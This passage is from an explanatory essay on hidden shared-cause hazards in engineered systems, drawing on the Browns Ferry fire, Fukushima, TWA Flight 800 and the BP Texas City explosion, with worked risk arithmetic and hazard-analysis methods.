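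When the insulation burned away, the bare wires touched and power flowed backwards from the lamps to the control panels. This kept circuit breakers open, which cut the power to safety equipment and made it impossible to operate the breakers normally. The resistors didn't prevent this, because the designers had not considered the kinds of short circuit that occurred. Operators worked out the problem during the fire and restored some circuits by disconnecting the lamps, replacing fuses and resetting breakers. Cooling a reactor doesn't require indicator lamps, so an engineer listing what the pumps depended on would probably have left them out.

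Some safety cables ran in metal conduits close to open trays of burning insulation, and the conduits protected them for only a short time. In other places, cables from both divisions shared a tray, although TVA's design criteria forbade it.

The review group that the NRC set up after the fire was fairly forgiving about all this. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), the group noted that the plant got its construction permit in 1966 and that much of what was evident after the fire had not been evident before. That seems right about the resistors, but less so about fire in general. Since 1971, a federal rule had required designers to minimise the probability and effects of fires, and Taylor and McGrattan count 39 fire-related incidents at American nuclear plants between 1968 and the Browns Ferry fire.

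TVA also had no insurance inspectors, who might have noticed the danger. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Proposed Restoration and Operational Testing of Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1976) pointed out that because TVA insured itself, its plants did not get the fire inspections that insurers normally gave private ones. A fire inspector would have started from what was in the room and how it might burn, whichever division it belonged to.

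### The arithmetic of backups

Suppose each of two divisions fails once in every 100 times that operators need it. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 times. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if nothing can disable both divisions at once.

Engineers often correct for this with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its twin. If the beta factor is 10 percent, the chance that both divisions fail is 0.1 × 0.01 for shared causes, plus (0.9 × 0.01)² for two separate failures. The total is about 0.0011, or roughly once in 900 times, which is about eleven times the chance if all failures were independent. Almost all of that total comes from shared causes, so making each division more reliable would hardly help unless it also reduced the shared failures.

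Analysts estimate beta factors from experience. The NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* has separate volumes on diesel generators, motor-operated valves, pumps and circuit breakers. Machines of the same type can share a manufacturing defect or a bad maintenance procedure, but a fire can disable machines of different types. The one at Browns Ferry disabled pumps, valves and instruments that had little in common except the route of their cables. Analysts would not find such a hazard in records of pump failures, so they have to look for it on a floor plan or in the building itself.

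### Rules for keeping cables apart

By 1981 the NRC had turned this into regulation. Its Appendix R gave plants that were operating before 1979 three main ways to protect redundant equipment in the same area from a single fire. They could separate the two sets with a barrier that would withstand fire for three hours. If they installed fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar system, they could instead enclose one set in a one-hour barrier or keep the sets at least 20 feet apart horizontally, with nothing combustible in between.

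The words "nothing combustible" caused trouble for the many plants that had covered their cables with a fire-retardant coating after the fire. Taylor and McGrattan explain that the NRC still counted coated cables as combustible, so those plants had to redo their analyses. Appendix R also covered wiring like that of the lamps, which the NRC called "associated circuits". Plants had to either separate these circuits as strictly as safety wiring or isolate them properly.

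The rules are simple to check but hard to apply to an existing plant. When TVA repaired Browns Ferry, it found 90 conduits that ran parallel to cable trays and too close to them, and it moved 44. It did not consider conduits that crossed over trays, because moving those was impractical. The NRC conceded that complete physical independence was unachievable there and accepted coatings and water sprays to compensate.

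Plant owners can also ask for exemptions, for instance to rely on manual actions by operators during a fire. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, complained in *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear* that TVA planned to rely on such actions without the legally required review.

### Tables of what depends on what

Before engineers can separate the things that matter, they need to know what those things are. A dependency table records this. It has a row for each safety function and lists every support system that the function needs. LaChance and colleagues' description of the fire contains enough detail to fill in part of one for Unit 1:

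| Safety function | Equipment | Support it needs | Effect of the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding water at high pressure | Two backup injection systems | 250-volt boards, which power valves on their steam lines | The boards failed |
| Lowering the pressure | Eleven relief valves | 250-volt boards for seven; compressed air for the other four | The boards failed, and so did a valve on the air line |
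| Adding water at low pressure | Core spray and residual heat removal systems | 480-volt boards | The boards failed |
| Monitoring the nuclear reaction | Neutron instruments | 120-volt supply | The supply failed |

The third column shows that the first two rows both rely on the 250-volt boards, which isn't apparent from the equipment list. Operators lower the pressure when they can't add water at high pressure, so the second row is a backup for the first. An analyst could have noticed this shared dependence without considering fire.

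Finding the rest requires another column in the table, showing where each cable and pipe runs. After the accident, TVA did something similar for its firefighting equipment. Its engineers listed what could disable each part of the fire-water and carbon dioxide systems, what would follow and how to correct it. They discovered that the power cables for all three fire pumps ran through one tunnel, so a fire there could have stopped all three. TVA agreed to add a diesel-driven pump in a different place, with a different source of water.

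Even with a column for location, the table could have omitted the lamps, because the pumps did not need them. The analyst also has to ask what is connected to each circuit, including anything the circuit does not need.

### Fukushima: a trigger from outside the site

Location mattered just as much at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, although nobody there set off the accident. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. Its emergency diesel generators started as designed, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of them and much of the switchgear that distributed their power.

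The plant's batteries were supposed to last up to eight hours while workers restored another supply. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, which compares the accident with the one at Browns Ferry, workers took nine days to restore power, and three reactor cores overheated in that time.

The latent hazard was that the same water could reach so much of the backup equipment. Some of the generators stayed dry but were useless because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. A dependency table with a column for height above sea level would have shown this. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived with its connections intact and kept Units 5 and 6 supplied with power.

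How far apart two generators must be depends on the trigger, since a gap of 20 feet does little good against a flood. The same earthquake brought down the grid connection and caused the tsunami, although the grid and the generators had looked independent because one was a network of distant power stations and the other was a set of engines on the site. An analyst who treated the sea as mere surroundings, or who studied earthquakes and floods separately, could easily have missed this link.

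The designers at Fukushima could not prevent earthquakes the way TVA could ban candles, but they could control where they put the generators and switchgear and how well they sealed the rooms.

### Putting numbers on a fire

Separation rules are the same for every room, even those where a fire would hardly matter. Fire risk assessment is a way to estimate which fires matter most. In the early 2000s the NRC began to let plants use it as an alternative to the older rules, and in 2005 the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, published a detailed method for it.

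For each possible fire, the analyst multiplies four numbers:

R = F × S × N × C

F is how often such a fire starts, per reactor per year. S is the severity fraction, the share of those fires that could grow large enough to damage important equipment. N is the chance that neither sprinklers nor people put the fire out before it does that damage. C is the chance that the core is damaged once that equipment fails. R is the fire's contribution to the yearly rate of core damage, and adding up R for all the fires gives the plant's total. LaChance and colleagues use a three-term version that combines S and N into a single chance that the fire damages the equipment.

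The numbers below are invented for illustration. They describe the same fire in two versions of a cable room:

| | Separated cables | Shared cables |
|---|---|---|
| F, fires per year | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| S, severity fraction | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| N, chance that suppression fails | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C, chance of core damage | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| R, core damage per year | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 |
| In other words | once in 10 million years | once in 500,000 years |

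The first three numbers multiply to 0.00001, so a damaging fire happens once in 100,000 years in either room. With separated cables, the fire destroys one division, and the core is in danger only if the other also happens to fail, a 1 in 100 chance in this example. With shared cables, the fire destroys both divisions, and the core is in danger unless the operators can improvise. If they fail one time in five, the room with shared cables is twenty times as dangerous. An analyst who worked from a diagram of two separate divisions would put 0.01 in both columns and miss the difference.

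### Can anyone trust the numbers?

Critics object that F is very uncertain, because serious fires at nuclear plants are rare and no two plants are quite alike. In the example, the same F appears in both columns, so sharing the cables is still twenty times worse even if F is wrong by a factor of ten. The method is therefore fairly good for choosing between two designs for the same room, but much weaker for judging whether the total risk is acceptable or whether to spend money on fires or on floods.

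The other factors depend on assumptions that can fail in a real fire. In 1984 a cable fire in a nearly finished reactor at Zaporizhzhya, in Soviet Ukraine, burned for more than 17 hours, including a pause after which it reignited. The NRC's *Analysis of Zaporizhzhya, Unit 1 Fire on January 27, 1984* compares the event with what fire risk models usually assume. Apparently, a cable ignited by itself, the fire overwhelmed its barriers, and it burned for hours after firefighters began work. Analysts generally thought each of these very unlikely.

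Suppose that, in the example, the barrier between the separated cables fails in one damaging fire out of ten, and the fire then destroys both divisions. The rate of core damage for the separated room would then nearly triple, from 0.0000001 to about 0.0000003 a year, and barrier failures would account for most of it.

The NRC replied that the Soviet plant was still under construction, that its detectors were not yet switched on, and that the firefighters came from outside and did not know the building, whereas American plants have their own fire brigades. It also noted that the models draw on records of actual fires, so they include some of this bad luck without describing it. These are reasonable points about how quickly people would find and fight a fire, but they are less convincing about the barriers. The Soviet barriers held for about two hours, while American analysts commonly assumed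 that theirs would last for their full rating, typically three hours.

Critics also point to the treatment of cables. *Comprehensive Cable Failures Analysis for Probabilistic Fire* cites a finding that earlier methods generally did not cover how to select cables, trace their routes and analyse their failures. Most early assessments assumed that a burned cable simply stopped its equipment from working. But a live wire can touch another wire and unintentionally start a pump or open a valve, which engineers call a "hot short". An assessment of the LaSalle plant in Illinois instead assumed that every damaged cable would put its equipment in the worst possible state. The choice of assumption can greatly affect the results. LaChance and colleagues mention one reactor design in which hot shorts accounted for more than 95 percent of the estimated core damage from fires.

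Researchers have responded to this criticism by collecting better evidence. Laboratories have burned cables connected to a typical valve circuit to see how often the valve's controls would operate by mistake, and a joint team from the NRC and industry has used such research to revise its guidance. But Taylor and McGrattan report that parts of the 2005 guidance on coated cables still lack supporting data. The NRC has finished a first round of tests but is withholding its conclusions until it knows how coatings behave as they age. It expects to complete that work by the end of the 2027 financial year.

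Analysts now also trace the cables for each piece of equipment and keep the results in a database, a procedure that the NRC's *Circuit Analysis Basics* (2014) teaches. This deals with the omission but relies on the plant's records. When LaChance and colleagues tried to reconstruct which circuits had failed at Browns Ferry, they could explain the strange alarms but could not prove their explanation, partly because nobody could be sure the plant matched its drawings. Some of the cables that burned in 1975 were in trays where the design criteria did not allow them, so a database compiled from the design would have listed them in the wrong place.

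## TWA Flight 800: a fuel tank heated by the machines beneath it

Aircraft designers also put unrelated equipment close together, because a fuselage has little room. On the early Boeing 747, the air-conditioning machinery sat directly under a fuel tank. Neither system needed the other to work, but on a warm day the machinery heated the tank until the vapour inside could burn. On 17 July 1996 the vapour exploded aboard TWA Flight 800, twelve minutes after the plane left New York for Paris, killing all 230 people on board.

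### An almost empty tank

The 747-100 has three fuel tanks in each wing and a centre tank in the fuselage between them. Crews fill the wing tanks first, and those tanks could hold all the fuel needed for the flight to Paris. The 12,890-gallon centre tank contained only about 50 gallons of leftover fuel.

Fuel vapour mixed with air explodes, not liquid fuel, so an almost empty tank is not necessarily safer than a full one. Fifty gallons was enough to supply the vapour, and air filled the rest of the tank. Such a tank is normally safe because cool jet fuel gives off too little vapour to burn.

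The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, explains in *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000) why this fuel was warm. Three air-conditioning units, called packs, sat in an enclosed bay, 2 to 12 inches below the tank. A pack cools hot compressed air for the cabin and gives off the heat it removes. Some of that heat passed up through the tank floor. Other manufacturers had put their packs elsewhere, such as in the nose of the DC-10 and the tail of the MD-80. Before Flight 800 left, two of its packs had been running for about two and a half hours on a warm evening.

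In July 1997 the NTSB repeated the flight as closely as it could with another early 747. It put 50 gallons of fuel in the centre tank, taken from an airliner that had just flown in from Athens, as the accident aircraft had. The crew ran the same two air-conditioning packs for two and three-quarter hours and took off within a minute of Flight 800's departure time. Parts of the packs reached 250 to 350°F (121 to 177°C). The air and vapour in the tank peaked at 145°F (63°C) just before the aircraft began to taxi. At 13,700 feet, where Flight 800 exploded, they were still at 101 to 127°F (38 to 53°C), depending on the part of the tank. One of the wing tanks, which had no machinery beneath it, had cooled to 65 to 75°F (18 to 24°C) by then.

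The investigators also sampled the vapour. Jet fuel vapour can burn once the weight of fuel in the air reaches between 0.032 and 0.038 times the weight of the air. The ratio was 0.034 during taxiing, 0.046 at about 10,000 feet and 0.054 at about 14,000 feet. It rose because air escaped through the tank's vents as the outside pressure fell, while the tank stayed warm enough to keep the fuel evaporating. The mixture was therefore borderline flammable on the ground and well above the threshold range by the height of the explosion.

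### The likeliest spark

Witnesses had reported a missile, and the FBI joined the investigation. Investigators examined 196 small holes in the wreckage for signs that a fast-moving fragment had made them. Only two holes showed any such sign, and whatever made them had come neither from outside the aircraft nor from a common point.

The NTSB never established what ignited the vapour. It thought the most likely cause was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage into it through the fuel gauge wires. Probes in the tank measure the fuel using only a few volts, and their wires run forward to the cockpit. Boeing allowed these wires to share bundles with others carrying up to 350 volts. If the insulation cracks, water or a metal shaving can bridge the gap between a high-voltage wire and a gauge wire.

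Laboratory tests showed that a short circuit between damaged wires could deliver enough energy to ignite the fuel vapour. The NTSB estimated that ignition would have taken between 0.5 and 500 millijoules. When technicians dripped water or lavatory fluid on damaged wires, the short circuits could pass about 400 millijoules to a neighbouring wire, and they sometimes continued for 25 minutes without tripping a circuit breaker. The current would still have needed somewhere to arc inside the tank. Sulphur in jet fuel slowly forms deposits on silver-plated parts, and these can let a current jump between contacts. Investigators found such deposits on the accident aircraft's fuel probes, and its maintenance records showed trouble with the fuel gauges.

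This sequence of events is plausible, but the NTSB could not confirm it because fire had damaged the gauge wiring too badly. It also could not determine where in the tank the explosion began.

Boeing's rules required engineers to separate the wiring of individual fuel pumps from other wires, but they did not require this for the fuel gauges. As with the indicator lamps at Browns Ferry, the wiring of a minor instrument gave stray current a path into a critical system.

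### Assuming the worst about the vapour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, and the manufacturers assumed that the vapour in every fuel tank was always flammable, so they tried to remove every possible source of ignition.

The FAA's *Trans World Airways Flight 800, N93119* describes a 1967 rule that required manufacturers to show that no part of a tank could get hot enough to ignite the fuel by itself, even if something failed. They also had to show that the components were "explosion proof". The gauge probes, for example, had withstood several thousand volts without producing a spark. Since the parts supposedly could not cause an explosion, airlines did not inspect them on a schedule and left them in place until they stopped working. Engineers also believed that circuit breakers would protect the wiring from every kind of fault.

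NASA officials had held much the same belief about ignition before the Apollo 1 fire. Here, though, it came with the seemingly cautious assumption that a tank is flammable all the time, which meant that heating the tank didn't change its assessed risk. The temperature rule didn't prevent the heating either, since 145°F is far below the temperature at which jet fuel ignites by itself. The rules therefore gave designers no reason to prefer a cool tank to a hot one. The NTSB listed both the reliance on preventing ignition and the heat sources under the tank as contributing factors in the accident.

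### Why nobody can list every spark

In 1999 the FAA proposed that manufacturers re-examine their fuel tanks, using failure modes analyses and fault trees to show that no ignition source could develop. The NTSB considered these methods useful but objected to treating them as proof.

Boeing drew up a fault tree for the centre tank at the NTSB's request. Specialists at NASA found many of its failure rates too low and wrote that the numbers "cannot stand up to peer review". Boeing had presented the results in a diagram and a table, but only one showed a risk within acceptable limits. The company replied that it had prepared the tree only for the investigation, without the review that certification would involve.

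That is a fair defence of Boeing, but better data would not have solved the larger problem. An analyst can estimate the probability of a failure only after somebody has thought of it. The NTSB gave the example of the Boeing 737's rudder. In 1999 a review board found catastrophic ways for it to fail that were missing from analyses submitted two years earlier. The proposed tank analyses would also deliberately leave out some causes, such as bombs and debris from a burst engine. Maintenance could not reliably catch the rest, because mechanics mostly inspect wiring by eye and cannot see a worn wire under a clamp.

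The FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001) required manufacturers to show that their designs ruled out ignition sources. The resulting reviews led to many repairs, but the FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) lists several dangers found only after the manufacturers had finished their reviews. A screw in a fuel pump on the Airbus A320 could work loose, fall into the electrical windings and cause a spark. A Boeing 777 flew for more than 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where the brakes get hot enough to ignite vapour. In 2006 a wing tank on a Boeing 727 exploded on the ground in Bangalore. Mechanics had fitted protective sleeves to its pump wires to prevent arcing, and early evidence suggested that the sleeves had worn out and made the wires unsafe.

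### Remove the spark or remove the vapour

An explosion needs both a latent hazard and a trigger, so in principle engineers can prevent it by removing either one. Removing triggers makes sense when they are few and known. Banning candles near foam, for example, cost very little and added no equipment that could itself fail. But engineers have to remove every trigger, including any that a mechanic or a well-meant repair introduces twenty years later.

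Removing the latent hazard, the flammable vapour in the tank, requires controlling one measurable condition and protects against triggers that nobody predicted. In 1989 a terrorist's bomb exploded aboard Avianca Flight 203 over Colombia. The NTSB concluded that the bomb did not compromise the aircraft's structure, but punctured the centre tank and ignited the vapour, which destroyed the aircraft. A review of fuel pumps and wiring would not have covered a bomb, but the FAA believes a system for controlling the vapour would have prevented the loss.

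An aircraft has to carry fuel. Engineers can cool it or reduce the oxygen above it, but in practice this only reduces how much of the time the tank is flammable, and the equipment adds weight and can break down. It therefore makes sense to do some of both, and the question is how much each contributes.

### Multiplying the two

The rate of explosions can be written as

E = I × F

where I is the rate at which ignition events occur in the tank and F is the fraction of the time that the tank is flammable.

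The FAA estimated that before the repairs that followed Flight 800, aircraft with heated centre tanks had one explosion in every 100 million flight hours. It also estimated that these tanks were flammable between 12 and 24 percent of the time. If the flammable share of the time, F, is 20 percent, then the ignition rate, I, must be one event in every 20 million hours, because four out of five ignition events would occur when the vapour couldn't burn. The table compares two ways of reducing the explosion rate. The FAA assumed that its rules on ignition would prevent half of future explosions, and it later set a limit of 3 percent on flammable time.

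| | Ignition events | Time flammable | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | One in 20 million hours | 20% | One in 100 million hours |
| Half the ignition events prevented | One in 40 million hours | 20% | One in 200 million hours |
| Flammable time reduced | One in 20 million hours | 3% | One in 667 million hours |
| Both | One in 40 million hours | 3% | One in 1.3 billion hours |

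To match the third row by preventing ignition alone, engineers would have to eliminate 85 percent of ignition events, including many they don't know about. Only the last row meets the usual target for catastrophic failures in aircraft, fewer than one per billion flight hours, and it does so narrowly. If the tank had been flammable only 12 percent of the time to begin with, the rate in the last row would be one in 800 million, too high to meet the target.

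The multiplication is valid only if ignition events are as common when the tank is flammable as when it is not. There is reason to doubt this, because the NTSB reports that heat speeds up the formation of sulphur deposits that can cause arcing, and that liquid fuel slows it by washing over the parts. A tank that is often hot and nearly empty is therefore both flammable more often and more likely to develop an ignition source.

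Suppose that ignition events are three times as common during flammable hours as during other hours, and still average one per 20 million hours overall. The flammable hours are 20 percent of the total but contain 43 percent of the ignition events (0.6 out of 1.4). The explosion rate becomes one per 47 million hours, more than twice what the simple multiplication gives. As at Browns Ferry, multiplying two averages hides a shared cause, in this case heat.

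A tank's average flammability across all operating hours can also understate the risk during the most dangerous part of a flight. Heated centre tanks without protection were flammable about half the time during climb. If climbs on hot days made up 5 percent of all operating hours, being flammable for half of that time would add only 2.5 percentage points to a tank's average. The centre-tank explosions on Flight 800 and on two Boeing 737s in Manila and Bangkok all happened in weather above 80°F (27°C), on the ground or soon after take-off.

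### The dispute over inerting

Within months of the accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to stop airliners from flying with explosive mixtures in their tanks. The NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean Trans World Airlines Flight 800* reproduces the recommendations, which included insulating tanks from hot equipment and inerting them. Inerting means pumping nitrogen-enriched air into a tank until it contains too little oxygen for anything to burn. As an interim measure, the NTSB suggested that airlines put cool fuel in the centre tank before departure.

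Military aircraft already had inerting systems, designed to keep the oxygen in a fuel tank at 9 percent or less, compared with about 21 percent in ordinary air, so that the tank could survive incendiary bullets. In the late 1990s, an industry advisory committee judged these systems too heavy, complicated, unreliable and expensive for airliners. The FAA's researchers then found that 12 percent oxygen was low enough to protect against the sparks and lightning that an airliner might encounter. A smaller and simpler system could achieve that, and the FAA flew prototypes on a 747, a 737 and an A320.

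The FAA's 2008 rule limited how often a fuel tank could be flammable, but it did not specifically require inerting. Manufacturers could choose how to meet the limits, or could instead keep an ignition from becoming an explosion, for instance by filling the tank with foam. They had to change existing designs if a tank was flammable more than 7 percent of the time on average. If they fitted a system to reduce flammability in a centre tank, the average could not exceed 3 percent. A separate 3 percent limit applied on the ground and during take-off and climb on days above 80°F, because a low overall average could conceal high flammability in those conditions. Airlines could not carry passengers in affected aircraft after 2016 without the protection. They got an extra year if they agreed to cool parked aircraft with the airport's air supply where available, which would reduce the need to run the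 air-conditioning packs.

The FAA expected the rule to affect about 5,000 aircraft. It estimated the initial cost of modifying an existing aircraft at $110,000 to $250,000, but an airline and an airline association cited European estimates of $600,000 to about $1 million for an Airbus.

The argument about whether the new equipment was worth the money depended mainly on how well ignition prevention already worked. The FAA assumed that ignition prevention would stop half of all explosions. The new equipment would then prevent about 1.5 more over 35 years, a benefit worth $657 million in present value. The Air Transport Association, which represented American airlines, said the figure should be 90 percent, in which case the equipment would prevent only about 0.3 explosions and the benefit would fall to a fifth of the FAA's estimate. Airbus suggested 75 to 90 percent and argued that, with the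 repairs made so far, tanks already met the target of one failure in a billion hours.

The association offered no data for its figure, and Sandia National Laboratories had reviewed the FAA's figure and found it reasonable. The ignition sources that kept turning up after the reviews are good evidence against the association's 90 percent, but they hardly prove the FAA's 50 percent, and the FAA also tested values from 25 to 75 percent. The starting rate of one explosion in 100 million hours was uncertain too, since it came from only three accidents. Most of the airlines and manufacturers who disputed it preferred one in 140 million, but the FAA replied that this gave the older designs credit for later repairs.

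Several critics objected that nitrogen could suffocate mechanics who entered the tanks. They cited a working group's estimate of 24 to 81 deaths between 2005 and 2020, a large number compared with the roughly 180 lives that the FAA's own figures imply the rule would save over 35 years. The FAA answered persuasively that the estimate relied on deaths in unrelated industries, including a case in which someone connected nitrogen to a nursing home's oxygen supply. Workplace rules already required mechanics to ventilate a tank and carry oxygen monitors. The FAA also left any deaths out of its costs, arguing that they would result from breaking those rules and not from its own. This argument is less convincing, because the FAA's case for inerting was that people make mistakes in maintenance. The agency did require warning signs on the access panels.

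Meanwhile, some of the work on ignition was running late. In its *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2004), the FAA moved the deadline for airlines' special fuel-tank maintenance programmes from December 2004 to December 2008.

### Searching by place

A functional analysis of the fuel system follows the fuel from the tanks to the engines, and a functional analysis of the air-conditioning system follows the air to the cabin. Analysts using either one might not consider how the air-conditioning packs and the fuel tank could affect each other. In a zonal hazard analysis they do, because they examine an aircraft, ship or building one space at a time and ask how the things in each space could affect each other.

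ASEMS Online's *Zonal Hazard Analysis*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, gives the example of an electrical junction box mounted below a water pipe. Both may be well designed, and the hazard comes only from where they are. The guidance also suggests looking at heat, vibration, moving parts, strain on cables and whether people can reach the equipment safely.

Chen and Fielding, in *A Zonal Safety Analysis Methodology for Preliminary Aircraft Systems and Structural Design* (2018), apply their method to a NASA concept for an airliner carrying liquid hydrogen. They divide the aircraft into zones and list everything in the zones they want to study. For each item, they record its built-in dangers and its "external failure modes", the ways its failure could affect its neighbours. They also collect rules for installing that kind of equipment. They then check the layout against these records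 and rules, rate each problem by severity and probability, and recommend changes. They make 56 findings and rate ten as extremely high risks, including the possibility of a hydrogen tank cracking and leaking.

For the centre tank of the 747, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Space | Source of danger | What it could affect | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay under the tank | Heat from packs working normally | Fuel in the tank gives off flammable vapour | Insulate the tank, ventilate the bay or move the packs |
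| Bay under the tank | A burst hot-air duct | The tank floor overheats | Detect the leak and shut off the air |
| Wheel well behind the tank | Hot brakes | Vapour escaping through an open hole catches fire | Check the hole's cover after maintenance |
| Wire bundles in the fuselage | Wires carrying up to 350 volts | Gauge wires carry the voltage into the tank | Separate and shield the gauge wires |

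The first row was the important one, and an analyst who listed only failures would have missed it because the packs were working as intended. An analyst using the Ministry of Defence's checklist would have found it, because the checklist covers heat whether or not anything has failed.

Even then, the analyst would have had to recognise the heat as a problem. Boeing's engineers presumably knew where the packs were. Someone checking the layout against the 1967 rule would have compared the tank's temperature with the temperature at which fuel ignites by itself, and approved the layout. Zonal analysis lists neighbouring equipment together, but whether analysts object to the arrangement depends on their standards and experience.

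Another difficulty is that the analyst needs to know exactly where everything goes, but detailed drawings appear late, when changes are expensive. Moving three air-conditioning packs, for example, is easy in a sketch but very hard in a finished aircraft. Chen and Fielding therefore adapted the standard method to use the overall layout and analyses of whole systems, before engineers had designed every component. They could not yet check the detailed wiring at that stage.

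For later inspections, *Method to Assist Zonal Safety Analysis for Large Civil Aircrafts* notes that checking a digital model is slow and that inspectors aboard a real aircraft can see only a limited area. The drawings may also be wrong. On several aircraft, the NTSB found high-voltage wires running beside gauge wires in ways that did not match the manufacturer's drawings.

Wiring is especially hard to analyze because it crosses zones. A short circuit behind a cockpit panel can put a voltage into a tank many feet away, so an analyst has to trace the gauge wires through every space they cross as well as inspect the space around the tank. Maintenance planners face the same problem. The European aviation regulator, EASA, publishes a procedure for them that includes separate tasks for wiring faults that a general inspection of a zone might not reveal.

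## BP Texas City: a vent stack, an idling truck and temporary offices

An oil refinery is made up of process units, each a group of towers, pumps and furnaces that does one job. Safety analysts usually study one unit at a time. On 23 March 2005, liquid escaped from a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary offices, and none of them was needed to run the unit.

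The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructs the day almost minute by minute in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

### How the tower overfilled

The unit made high-octane ingredients for petrol. After a month of maintenance, staff were restarting part of it, including a 170-foot distillation tower. The tower separated light liquid from heavy by boiling, and liquid normally filled only its bottom few feet.

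The level instrument covered a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the tower. The written procedure called for a reading of 50 percent, or about 6.5 feet. Operators usually filled the tower higher because the level tended to swing during start-ups and a low level could damage a furnace. At 3:09 am an alarm sounded at 7.6 feet. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at 7.9 feet but failed to. The night crew stopped filling when the instrument read 99 percent, but the liquid was actually at about 13 feet.

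The day crew resumed filling at 9:51 with the outlet valve shut. Staff had misunderstood each other about where to send the tower's products, and the operator at the control board believed he should not send the heavy liquid to storage. For about three hours liquid went in and almost none came out, while the reading fell:

| Time | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
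| 11:50 am | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 pm | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 pm | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The instrument measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged cylinder. Once liquid covers the cylinder completely, adding more doesn't change the reading, which depends only on the liquid's density. Technicians had not calibrated the instrument for this liquid at its working temperature, so it read less than 100 percent even when submerged. As the furnace heated the liquid and made it less dense, the reading drifted down. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed, so the display looked normal. Nobody could check the level by eye because the tower's sight glass had been too dirty to use for several years.

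Around 12:40 the crew noticed high pressure and began opening the outlet valve. Liquid started to leave at 12:59. This made matters worse at first, because the hot outgoing liquid warmed the incoming liquid through a heat exchanger, and the contents of the tower expanded. At 1:14 liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down to three safety valves. The weight of the liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, and the valves opened as designed.

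### From the safety valves to the trailers

The safety valves discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel for whatever the unit releases in an emergency. Liquid was supposed to collect at the bottom while vapour rose through a stack that opened to the air nearly 120 feet up. The drum and stack together held about 22,800 gallons, but the valves released 51,900 gallons in six minutes. Some of it drained into the sewer, and about 7,600 gallons erupted from the top of the stack.

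The falling liquid broke into droplets when it hit pipes and steelwork, so it evaporated quickly. The fire burned about 200,000 square feet.

A diesel pickup truck was idling about 25 feet from the drum. A diesel engine burns whatever fuel reaches its cylinders, so it can over-rev if it draws in flammable vapour with the air. Witnesses heard or saw this engine over-revving, and one saw sparks from a backfire ignite the cloud. The CSB considers the truck the most likely ignition source, although BP's interim *Texas City Investigation Report* had called the source unknown. Investigators also considered an electrical building, a lit furnace and a second diesel truck with its ignition switched on, but the pattern of blast damage suggested that the explosion had not started at any of them. With so many possible ignition sources nearby, switching off the first truck might only have delayed the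 explosion.

Operators heard over the radio that the stack was overflowing moments before the blast, too late to sound the emergency alarm. The drum's high-level alarm did not work because its float was damaged. The CSB believes a working alarm might have given some people time to leave.

The two nearest trailers were wooden and stood about 120 and 136 feet from the drum. Twelve people died in or around the larger one, where a weekly meeting had raised the number of people from the usual 13 to 22. Three died in the smaller one. All 15 died of blunt injuries, probably from pieces of the trailers. According to Kaszniak, a CSB investigator quoted by the trade site Reliable Plant, an explosion is more likely to injure or kill someone inside a trailer than someone in the open.

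### Who was responsible for the surroundings

The overfilled tower caused these deaths only because the drum could not hold the liquid, something ignited the vapour and people were close by. Different parts of the refinery were responsible for the drum, the ignition sources and where people were located.

Refinery managers and engineers were responsible for the drum, which dated from the 1950s. Amoco, which owned the refinery before merging with BP, had a standard that prohibited new open stacks. When the refinery made major modifications, the standard also required it to connect old stacks to a closed system or a flare, which burns off the gas. In 1997 Amoco replaced the corroded drum and stack with similar equipment but did not add a flare. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it large enough for this one as well. The refinery manager left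 this unit out to save $150,000 by using a smaller pipe. The drum served 58 safety valves on equipment throughout the unit, and BP could not produce a calculation showing that it was large enough.

A site-wide traffic policy governed vehicles, as did special plans that the coordinators of each maintenance shutdown wrote. A map posted in the trailers showed that parking beside the unit was prohibited, but nobody enforced the ban, and about 70 vehicles were nearby. Neither the policy nor the shutdown plan restricted vehicles during start-ups, although Amoco had found in 1996 that incidents were ten times as likely during a start-up as in normal operation.

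Most of the trailers served a maintenance project on another unit across the road, and staff chose their location mainly for convenience. BP's safety review for starting up a unit required senior managers to confirm that unnecessary people had left that unit and the neighbouring ones. The area's safety coordinator did not know that the review applied, so nobody carried it out.

The crew had not followed the start-up procedure, as BP emphasised in its interim report, but the CSB found that the level had gone beyond the instrument's range in 15 of the unit's last 19 start-ups. Retraining one crew would not have moved the drum, the trucks or the trailers.

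### HAZOP: searching with guide words

BP and Amoco had analysed the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003 with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team from several disciplines divides the plant into sections, often called nodes, such as a vessel or a length of pipe. The team states what each section is meant to do, then combines guide words with quantities such as flow, level and pressure to identify possible deviations, for example "no flow" or "more level" (overfilling). For each deviation, the team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends action if the safeguards seem inadequate.

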